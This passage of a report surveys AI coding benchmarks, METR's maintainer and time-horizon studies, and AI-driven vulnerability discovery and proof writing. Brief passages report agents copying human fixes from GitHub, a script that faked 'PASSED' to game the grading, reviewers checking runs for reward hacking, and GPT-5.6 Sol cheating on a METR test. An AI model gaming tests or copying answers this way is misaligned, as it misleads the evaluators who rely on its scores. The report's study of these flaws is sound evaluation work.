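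On V2, Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 resolves 99.1% and GPT-6 Astra resolves 96.9%. Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the 11 systems tested, resolves 87.2%. The audit may slightly favour Opus 5. Dan and colleagues ran Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task and investigated their failures, so they were more likely to repair a task that unfairly failed one of these two models than one that unfairly failed another model. A subset of 51 hard tasks still separates the systems well, with scores from 52.9% to 98.0%.

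*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had replaced Pro with DeepSWE, whose 113 problems require adding new features rather than fixing bugs.

### Why Pro scores vary so much

Published scores for the same model on Pro can differ by more than ten points. The launch score for GPT-5 was 23.3%, but Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, which lets models take up to 250 turns with no limit on cost, gives GPT-5 at high reasoning effort 36.3%. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models in two scaffolds, a plain one that offers only a command line and OpenAI's own Codex. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the results with the scores that OpenAI published:

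| Model | Plain scaffold | Codex | Reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

The scaffold made much more difference to the two smaller models. Nano trailed the full model by 13 points in the plain scaffold and by less than three in Codex.

Scaffolds also affect scores on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in a minimal scaffold and 63.7% in its developer's scaffold, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores rose significantly after Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026. A developer's scaffold does not always produce the higher score. In Vals AI's runs, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in a minimal scaffold and 76.4% in Codex, its developer's scaffold.

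Scores on Pro also varied because agents could sometimes find the answer. The tasks came in containers, packaged copies of a project with everything it needs to run. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that the public containers still held the project's later history, including the human fix. This raised the scores of affected models by up to 6.9 points. The group's scaffold matched or beat the published figure in 61 of 66 comparisons, and four of the five exceptions were on Pro.

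Agents with an internet connection could also look up the fix. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the human solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 account for almost 16 percentage points on a 731-task benchmark.

The original grading was also flawed because it ran the tests on the same virtual machine the agent had just used. To demonstrate this, the V2 team wrote a script that fixed nothing and only replaced the Python program with one that prints "PASSED", and it got full marks. V2 cuts off the agent's internet access and grades each patch in a fresh container. A Pro score published without these details could be off by more than the usual gap between one model and its successor.

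### Would a maintainer accept the fix?

Projects don't merge a change just because it passes the tests. In March 2026 METR published a careful study of how much this matters. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest), who reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 issues. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For the main analysis, METR sent the maintainers only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted the rest as rejected.

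The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. But the automatic checks that projects usually run were not available, and METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Because reviewers differ and standards change, METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%.

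Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24.2 points below the test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have made it into the project.

The maintainers rejected changes mainly because the code quality was poor (bad style or disregard for the project's conventions), because the change broke other code, or because it did not fix the bug despite passing the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its changes didn't fix the bug. On many issues where earlier models' changes had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's changes failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

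METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while the human changes in the reference set were already finished and reviewed. Better instructions about a project's conventions might fix many of the quality problems. On the other hand, the agents did not have to write tests. METR also saw signs that acceptance rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this is weaker when the sample includes only models that led the field at release.

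One smaller result seems to conflict with OpenAI's audits. METR also had maintainers review 31 AI changes, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests, and they would have accepted a change for only one of those issues. They would probably have accepted more if strict tests often rejected good fixes. But the sample is small and not random, and a change that fails an unfair test may still be wrong.

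An earlier METR experiment, reported in *Research Update* (2025), used bigger code changes. It compared automatic scoring with holistic scoring, in which a person judges the whole pull request, including its tests, documentation and formatting.

| | METR, August 2025 | METR, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18 issues from 2 large projects | 95 issues from 3 projects in SWE-bench Verified |
| Average size of the human change | Over 500 lines | About 17 lines |
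| Models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Five, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Reviewers | METR's own researchers | Four maintainers |
| Human changes reviewed | None | 47, with 68% accepted |
| AI changes fit to merge | None of 15 | About half of those that passed the tests, after adjustment |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs in the 2025 experiment. Four of the 15 changes that METR reviewed by hand had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the core of the task wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to bring one of these four up to standard, and 42 minutes for a change in the whole set. The original maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the drafts that passed may have left about a third of the work. METR calls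 these estimates very rough, and they don't show whether such drafts save programmers time overall.

Neither study covers a model released after 2025. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had already improved on code quality, so the gap may be smaller by now. The 97% score on SWE-bench Verified can't show whether it is, because it measures only whether code passes tests.

### People and AI on the same bugs

Very few studies give the same bugs to people and AI systems and score or time both. METR's maintainer study comes closest, but it compares one-shot AI changes with human changes that had already passed review. METR suggests a future study that times how long people and agents take to produce a finished patch.

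SWE-bench can't fill the gap because it has no human score in the ordinary sense. The human fix passes every test because the tests came with it, so an AI system can at best match it. An engineer who saw only the issue text and had one attempt at hidden tests would surely score below 100%. Given how many of the tests OpenAI found unfair, that engineer might well score below Opus 5's 97%. The V2 engineers who re-solved tasks from the text alone were in roughly this position, but they did so to check the instructions, and Dan and colleagues give no overall success rate for them.

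The only figures for human speed are estimates. SWE-bench Verified estimates that 194 of its 500 tasks would take a person less than 15 minutes, 261 would take between 15 minutes and an hour, and 45 would take longer. Opus 5 averaged under ten minutes, and it solved 90% of the 42 tasks estimated at one to four hours. Agents are probably faster than most engineers at producing a first fix that passes the tests, at least on popular open-source Python projects. There is much less evidence on how long agents and engineers take to produce a change that a maintainer will merge.

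All of these bugs had also been reported by someone. According to *PROBE* (2026), agents that search for unreported bugs find a different mix from the one maintainers fix, with more logic errors that make a program subtly wrong.

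## Finding unknown faults and diagnosing failures in running systems

Two kinds of debugging begin without a bug report: searching code for faults that nobody has noticed, often to find them before an attacker does, and working out why a running service failed from the data it recorded at the time. AI systems now find unknown faults faster than people can fix them, but they still misdiagnose a large share of outages.

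### How the search works

Software teams have long searched for unknown faults with audits and fuzzers. In an audit, an expert reads the code and thinks about what could go wrong. This catches subtle faults, but it is slow and few people do it well. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of random inputs and records any that make it crash. It costs little and can run for years, but it may never generate the rare input that triggers a fault, and it usually misses faults that produce a wrong answer without a crash.

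An AI agent reads the code as an auditor would until it suspects a fault. It then writes an input that should trigger the fault, runs the program, and drops the suspicion unless the program misbehaves. In February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic described giving Claude Opus 4.6 a simulated computer, some open-source projects and ordinary tools, with no special instructions. On Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, the model tried fuzzing and then reading through the code, and found nothing. It then searched the project's history, found an old security fix, and looked for other places that needed the same fix. It found one and confirmed it with a file that crashed the program. By the time they published, the team had validated more than 500 severe flaws, some of them decades old and some in heavily fuzzed projects.

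The team looked for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, because these are easy to confirm. The program crashes, or a checking tool raises an alarm. Logic bugs are harder to confirm because the program keeps running while it breaks a rule it was meant to follow, and often nobody has written that rule down.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reported in December that Anthropic had later tested four ways of finding logic bugs. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 old code from four open-source projects, containing 21 bugs that have since been fixed, and allowed it three tries at each bug with each method. A bug counted as found if the model submitted an input on which the old and the repaired code behaved differently.

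| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code and testing suspicions | 11 | 20 |
| Arguing in prose that the code is correct, and looking for gaps in the argument | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution, which works out mathematically which inputs reach a given line | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |

The model found nearly every bug when it was told which rule the code should obey, so the hard part is mostly guessing what the code is meant to do. Newer models are better at this. Given only the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

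Some of that improvement may come from memory. When asked about the bugs without seeing the code, Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed by the end of 2024. No model recalled anything about nine of the 21 bugs. Mythos 5.2 found five of those nine and ten of the other 12, while Opus 4.5 found one of the nine and Sonnet 4.5 found none. The improvement is therefore real but probably smaller than in the overall results. The test involved no human auditors.

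Fuzzing is still useful when a model directs it well. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a system in which a model infers rules that a program should obey, and a fuzzer then tries to break them. The system found 34% to 370% more bugs than leading AI agents working without this process. The test used a different set of bugs from Anthropic's, which may be why fuzzing did so much better here. Models can also write the fuzzer. A writer at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, had AI write and adjust a fuzzer without ever reading its code. The fuzzer found bugs in compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions.

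### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a contest to test whether software could find and repair vulnerabilities, which are faults an attacker could use, without human help. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, describes how teams built systems to do this in real C and Java projects. The organisers planted faults in the code, so they had known faults to test the systems against. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025.

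Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted faults and repaired 43. The official percentages differ. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 planted faults, which means the systems found 77% and repaired 61%. DARPA's results page gives 86% and 68%, which fit a total of 63, the number of challenges in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. DARPA's page also describes the 68% as a share of the faults found, but 43 out of 54 is 80%. Both sets of percentages are far higher than the 37% and 25% DARPA reported for the semifinal a year earlier.

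The systems also found 18 faults that nobody had planted, six in C code and 12 in Java, and produced 11 patches for them. The maintainers of one project found and fixed one of the 18 in parallel.

Repairs took 45 minutes on average. DARPA's usual cost figure is about $152 per successful task, but a task could be a report or a patch, and several teams could succeed at the same one. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total on computing, including $82,000 for language models. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct faults found, with all the teams searching the same code. DARPA compares its $152 with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison favors the systems, because bounties pay for unknown flaws in real products and most of the faults in the final were planted. No human auditors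 were given the same code for a direct comparison.

Two of the three winning teams combined language models with older methods such as fuzzing. The third, Theori, relied mostly on models and spent the least per repaired fault, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. DARPA then paid the finalists to work on important open-source software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

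### From slop to backlog

Maintainers had good reason to distrust AI-written bug reports, because a model can produce a plausible but wrong report in seconds and a maintainer may need hours to refute it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) notes that such reports were mostly known as "unwanted slop" a few months earlier.

Mozilla's new system writes and runs a test for each suspected bug before reporting it, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*. With Claude Mythos Preview, it found 271 of the 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in April 2026. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, according to daily.dev's summary. The system runs on Mozilla's existing fuzzing infrastructure, which most open-source projects don't have.

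The largest search so far is part of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. People, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical.

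The 9% may not hold for the other findings, more than 21,000 of which had never had an outside reviewer. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports a warning from the security company Echo that the findings sent for review were probably not a random sample.

The best-documented disagreement is over curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on an enormous number of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, titled his post on the Mythos scan *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) and stressed that there was only one. The scan had claimed five vulnerabilities. Three were false alarms about documented behaviour, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity, as Security Affairs' *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw* reported. Stenberg saw no sign that the model did better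 than earlier AI tools that had searched curl.

Whether this is a poor result depends partly on whether the goal is to find bugs or vulnerabilities. In June, Stenberg and the other maintainers reviewed another 45 AI-generated findings and confirmed five as vulnerabilities, or 11%. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. The AI was therefore right that something was wrong in 41 cases, but usually mistaken about whether it was a security problem. That is impressive for debugging, but the team had to sort through all 45 findings to identify the five urgent ones.

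Mythos also overstates how serious its findings are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger in September. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Severity depends heavily on how people set up and use the software, which the source code doesn't show. In one case described by Help Net Security, the model called a flaw critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would need privileged access to exploit it.

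Few of the findings have led to fixes. Of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported by May, maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Garrity found that the total had reached 26,153 findings by September, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as patched. Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, takes the withdrawals as a reason to doubt Anthropic's accuracy rate. That doesn't quite follow, since more than 2,000 reports were still open and withdrawing a report takes less time than fixing a flaw. The mismatch between the two counts of fixed flaws is harder to explain. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better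 than other models and objects that Anthropic won't release the details.

One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems with Mythos Preview, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team considers the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic's report gives no figures for either rate.

### The PHP flaws

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Patch the Planet, with the security firm Trail of Bits. According to techtrenches.dev's *AI Finds the Holes*, the programme covered 19 open-source projects in its first week in June 2026 and produced 64 pull requests. Trail of Bits engineers checked every finding before a maintainer saw it.

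The programme led to the discovery of two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. The flaws could let an outsider take over a web server, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites* (2026) credits a researcher at the security company Calif, who used GPT-5.6 Sol in an August audit that OpenAI funded. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) credits Wiz, a security company that belongs to Google Cloud. Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and also had AI test the patches.

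People had looked at this code for decades. Calif's chief executive said someone had noticed this type of bug long ago, but people dismissed it as too hard to exploit. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes Wiz's researchers as saying that showing the danger was at the edge of what human researchers could manage, and that AI greatly lowered the barrier. The models may therefore have contributed less by first suspecting the bug than by doing the long work of showing that it was dangerous. Wiz's co-founder said people would probably never have found the flaws, but Wiz has a commercial interest in saying so.

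Fixing the PHP flaws took a lot of work. News of them leaked two days before the fixes were released, and government, healthcare and education sites across Europe went offline as a precaution, according to TechRadar's *PHP releases emergency fixes* (2026). The official releases covered only PHP 8.2 and newer, but over a third of PHP sites ran older versions. The PHP team also published minimal patches for three older versions, though many neglected sites will probably never install them.

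### Proving that a fault is absent

Searching a program can turn up faults but can't show that none are left, whereas formal verification can show that the program has a precisely stated property. Someone writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must or must not do, and then a proof that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing these proofs suits language models unusually well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

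On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, so each already had small test programs that feed it inputs. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed check, on any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and the proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

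The usual human comparison is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The two projects are only loosely comparable. The seL4 proof shows that the code meets a specification that people had to write. Claude's proofs show that certain test programs don't crash, so a library could pass and still give wrong answers. The tests also supplied most of the specification. Claude's proofs assume a single-threaded program on a simplified model of Linux and one type of chip. Claude had to repair some of the libraries first and couldn't complete a proof for others.

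Google DeepMind's November 2026 proof for the messaging app Signal is more like seL4. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how Gemini 4 Carbon agents, directed by people, proved that the compiled encryption code matches its specification. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long, and the agents passed 1% of the code to people for review.

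AI systems clearly write proofs faster than people, since no human team could produce even a few million lines in weeks. Deciding what to prove still takes people a lot of time. The software company Succinct reported in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that writing and checking the definitions took more human effort than the proofs, because Claude's definitions were so hard to read. Even a perfect proof covers only what the specification mentions, and Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that designers can't foresee everything that will happen once people use the software.

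### Tracing an outage to its cause

A large online service consists of many small programs that call one another. When one fails, the programs that depend on it often fail too, so an engineer may get a dozen alerts, none of them for the original failure. To find it, the engineer can use logs (messages the programs write as they run), measurements such as response times, and traces, which follow a single request from one program to the next.

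Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (May 2026) is a benchmark for this work, with 59 incidents that people wrote from real events. All of them take place on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running such services. The agent gets a frozen record of each incident and has to name the components responsible. In an example from besthub.dev's *First Enterprise IT Ops Agent Benchmark Shows Claude Leads*, the agent uses the alerts to find the time of the failure, then uses the traces and logs to narrow the problem to traffic from the website's front end. On the map of services it finds the single correct answer, a network rule that blocks all of that traffic.

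An agent scores zero on an incident if it misses any of the causes. If it names them all, its score is the share of the components it named that are causes, so naming one true cause and three other components gives 25%. Listing every component in the system would therefore score close to zero. The final score is an average over incidents, so 50% does not mean that the agent solved half of them.

*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score at launch, 46.7%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 45.8%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. The top score had risen by less than ten points in six months. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, took the fewest steps per incident but was not in the top three.

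The leaderboard has no human baseline, and an engineer would work under different conditions. A live system keeps changing, which makes the evidence harder to interpret, but the engineer can restart a component, undo a recent change or ask a colleague what they did an hour ago.

Results from one system may not carry over to another. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, 2026) examined benchmarks for finding root causes. Choosing a method by its overall score on the other systems meant choosing the worse method for up to five of the 11 systems, and in one case the chosen method scored 24.8 percentage points lower than the better one.

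Companies have the best data on real outages, but the published reports mostly come from vendors. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has an incident agent that gathers evidence, proposes causes and tests each one. The company evaluates the agent on real incidents that hundreds of its own teams collected and labelled. These are more realistic than 59 written incidents, but Datadog chose them and sells the agent.

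Fault discovery has advanced faster than diagnosis, largely because each suspected fault is easy to check. In Anthropic's test of logic bugs, the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and a wrong guess did almost no harm. A diagnosis is harder to check because an outage happens once, the logs may not have recorded the decisive event, and a service that recovers after a fix might have recovered anyway. AI systems also do worse at finding faults when they have to rely on evidence like this. Mythos can run the code to check whether a suspected flaw is real, but this doesn't show how much the flaw matters on other people's servers, and its severity ratings are much less reliable than its findings.

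## Long software tasks and the time-horizon measure

Scores on different benchmarks have no common scale, so nobody can say whether 97% on SWE-bench Verified is a greater achievement than 56% on ITBench-AA's outages. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, avoids this problem with its time horizon, which is measured in human working time and usually stated for a 50% or 80% chance of success. Models from 2019 and 2026 can therefore go on the same chart.

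### From timed people to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Five of them show the range:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up simple facts on Wikipedia |
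| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite part of a tool that tests trading strategies so that it runs about 30 times faster on graphics chips |

METR counts work as one long task only if people couldn't easily split it up. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers their earlier attempts.

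METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. One very slow person distorts this less than an ordinary average. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. If nobody succeeded, or nobody tried, a researcher or an outside expert estimates the time.

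Each agent then attempts every task, usually six to eight times. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail. Some tasks are scored on a sliding scale, and for these METR sets a pass mark based on human scores. On the machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours, for example, an agent must match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also check runs that look like reward hacking.

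The last step is to fit a curve to the agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h₅₀ is the agent's 50% horizon, and β controls how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Software fits h₅₀ and β to the agent's passes and failures, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones. When t equals h₅₀, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is exactly one half.

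The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. If P is 0.8, the exponential term must be 1/4, which means that β(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t) = ln 4. Solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h₅₀ · 2^(−ln 4/β)

With β = 0.69, which is the natural logarithm of 2, the power is −2 and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The whole formula then shrinks to h₅₀ / (h₅₀ + t). An invented agent with that slope and a four-hour horizon would do this well:

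| Human time | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

Real curves are often flatter. The first paper found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. Figures in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) show a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour for Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.4.

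These figures describe how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent runs. An agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish tasks of that difficulty in a fraction of the time. An agent that spends a whole day renaming files has not shown a long horizon, because the work is easy and anyone could divide it up.

### From two seconds to twelve hours

METR has measured models going back to GPT-2. The table lists some that led the field when they were released, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

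| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The estimates are not perfectly consistent, because GPT-2's comes from the original tasks and the others from a later set. METR also corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, lowering recent models' figures by up to 20%, but only the Opus 4.6 row includes the correction.

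Part of the growth came from agents recovering better from their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1 did so in only two of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, twice as often as GPT-4.

The doubling time, the time in which the leading horizon doubles, was 207 days in the original paper, or about seven months, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. METR then released a second version of its tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and changed 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could cheat. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. These are the doubling times for the two versions, with the models METR had measured by then:

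| Models released | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In both versions, horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. But changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from about five and a half months to just over four. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The 2019 row barely changed because version 1.1 reuses the old estimates for the three earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the trend depends somewhat on which tasks METR happened to add.

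A doubling of the time horizon may not always mean the same amount of progress. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. An AI system whose time horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their formula also did better than METR's at predicting results that weren't used to fit it. They don't dispute the overall exponential growth, but some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 was probably easier to achieve than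 it looked.

### Running out of hard tasks

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails, and by early 2026 it was short of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken contractors eight hours or less.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 was affected most, with an interval running from less than one working day to more than a working week. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the central figure was twice that of GPT-5.2, a model only two months older, and that nobody could tell whether the jump was real or a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein had warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

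METR's own checks support Rein's point. About 15% of the tasks have public descriptions and solutions. When METR excluded these tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of research-engineering problems, including one that Opus 4.6 solved in every run after Opus 4.5 had failed it every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is very good at such optimisation problems.

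Results on short tasks can also affect the curve in odd ways. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the curve no longer had to stay shallow to account for a few silly mistakes on easy tasks. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Across the alternative curves that METR considered reasonable, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two.

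In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. METR did not extend the chart for the next half year. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the model's cheating spoiled the test.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November 2026. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the old set. Progress is still exponential on tasks that a program can check, though models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement.

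Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but timing people on them is expensive. The engineers who attempted METR's earlier tasks earned $50 to $100 an hour before bonuses. At those rates, having three people attempt one 40-hour task would cost $6,000 to $12,000, and some of them would probably fail.

### Do agents beat the people METR timed?

The time horizon doesn't show whether an agent outperforms people, because the formula includes how long a task took the people who finished it but not how many people finished. In the original data, people passed 236 of 249 attempts at the tasks of 30 seconds or less, but only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer ones. An agent that passes half of the long tasks may therefore do about as well as the people METR hired.

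Some analysts have also fitted the same kind of curve to the people's results to find the task length at which it crosses the agent's curve. The agent is more reliable than the people on tasks shorter than that and less reliable on longer ones. On version 1.0 of the tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of only 2.3 hours but stayed ahead of the people up to about 4.5 hours, where both failed more often than not. On this measure the leading horizon doubled about every 1.9 months.

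Then Opus 4.5 came out, and its curve crossed the human one at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. That figure is absurd as a literal estimate. The people who make the argument instead conclude that Opus 4.5 had caught up with METR's human results at every length of task that matters, and that METR needs better human results.

The arithmetic explains the enormous number. Suppose the agent's curve has horizon hₐ and slope βₐ, and the people's curve has hₚ and βₚ. The curves cross at the length t where:

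log₂ t = (βₐ log₂ hₐ − βₚ log₂ hₚ) / (βₐ − βₚ)

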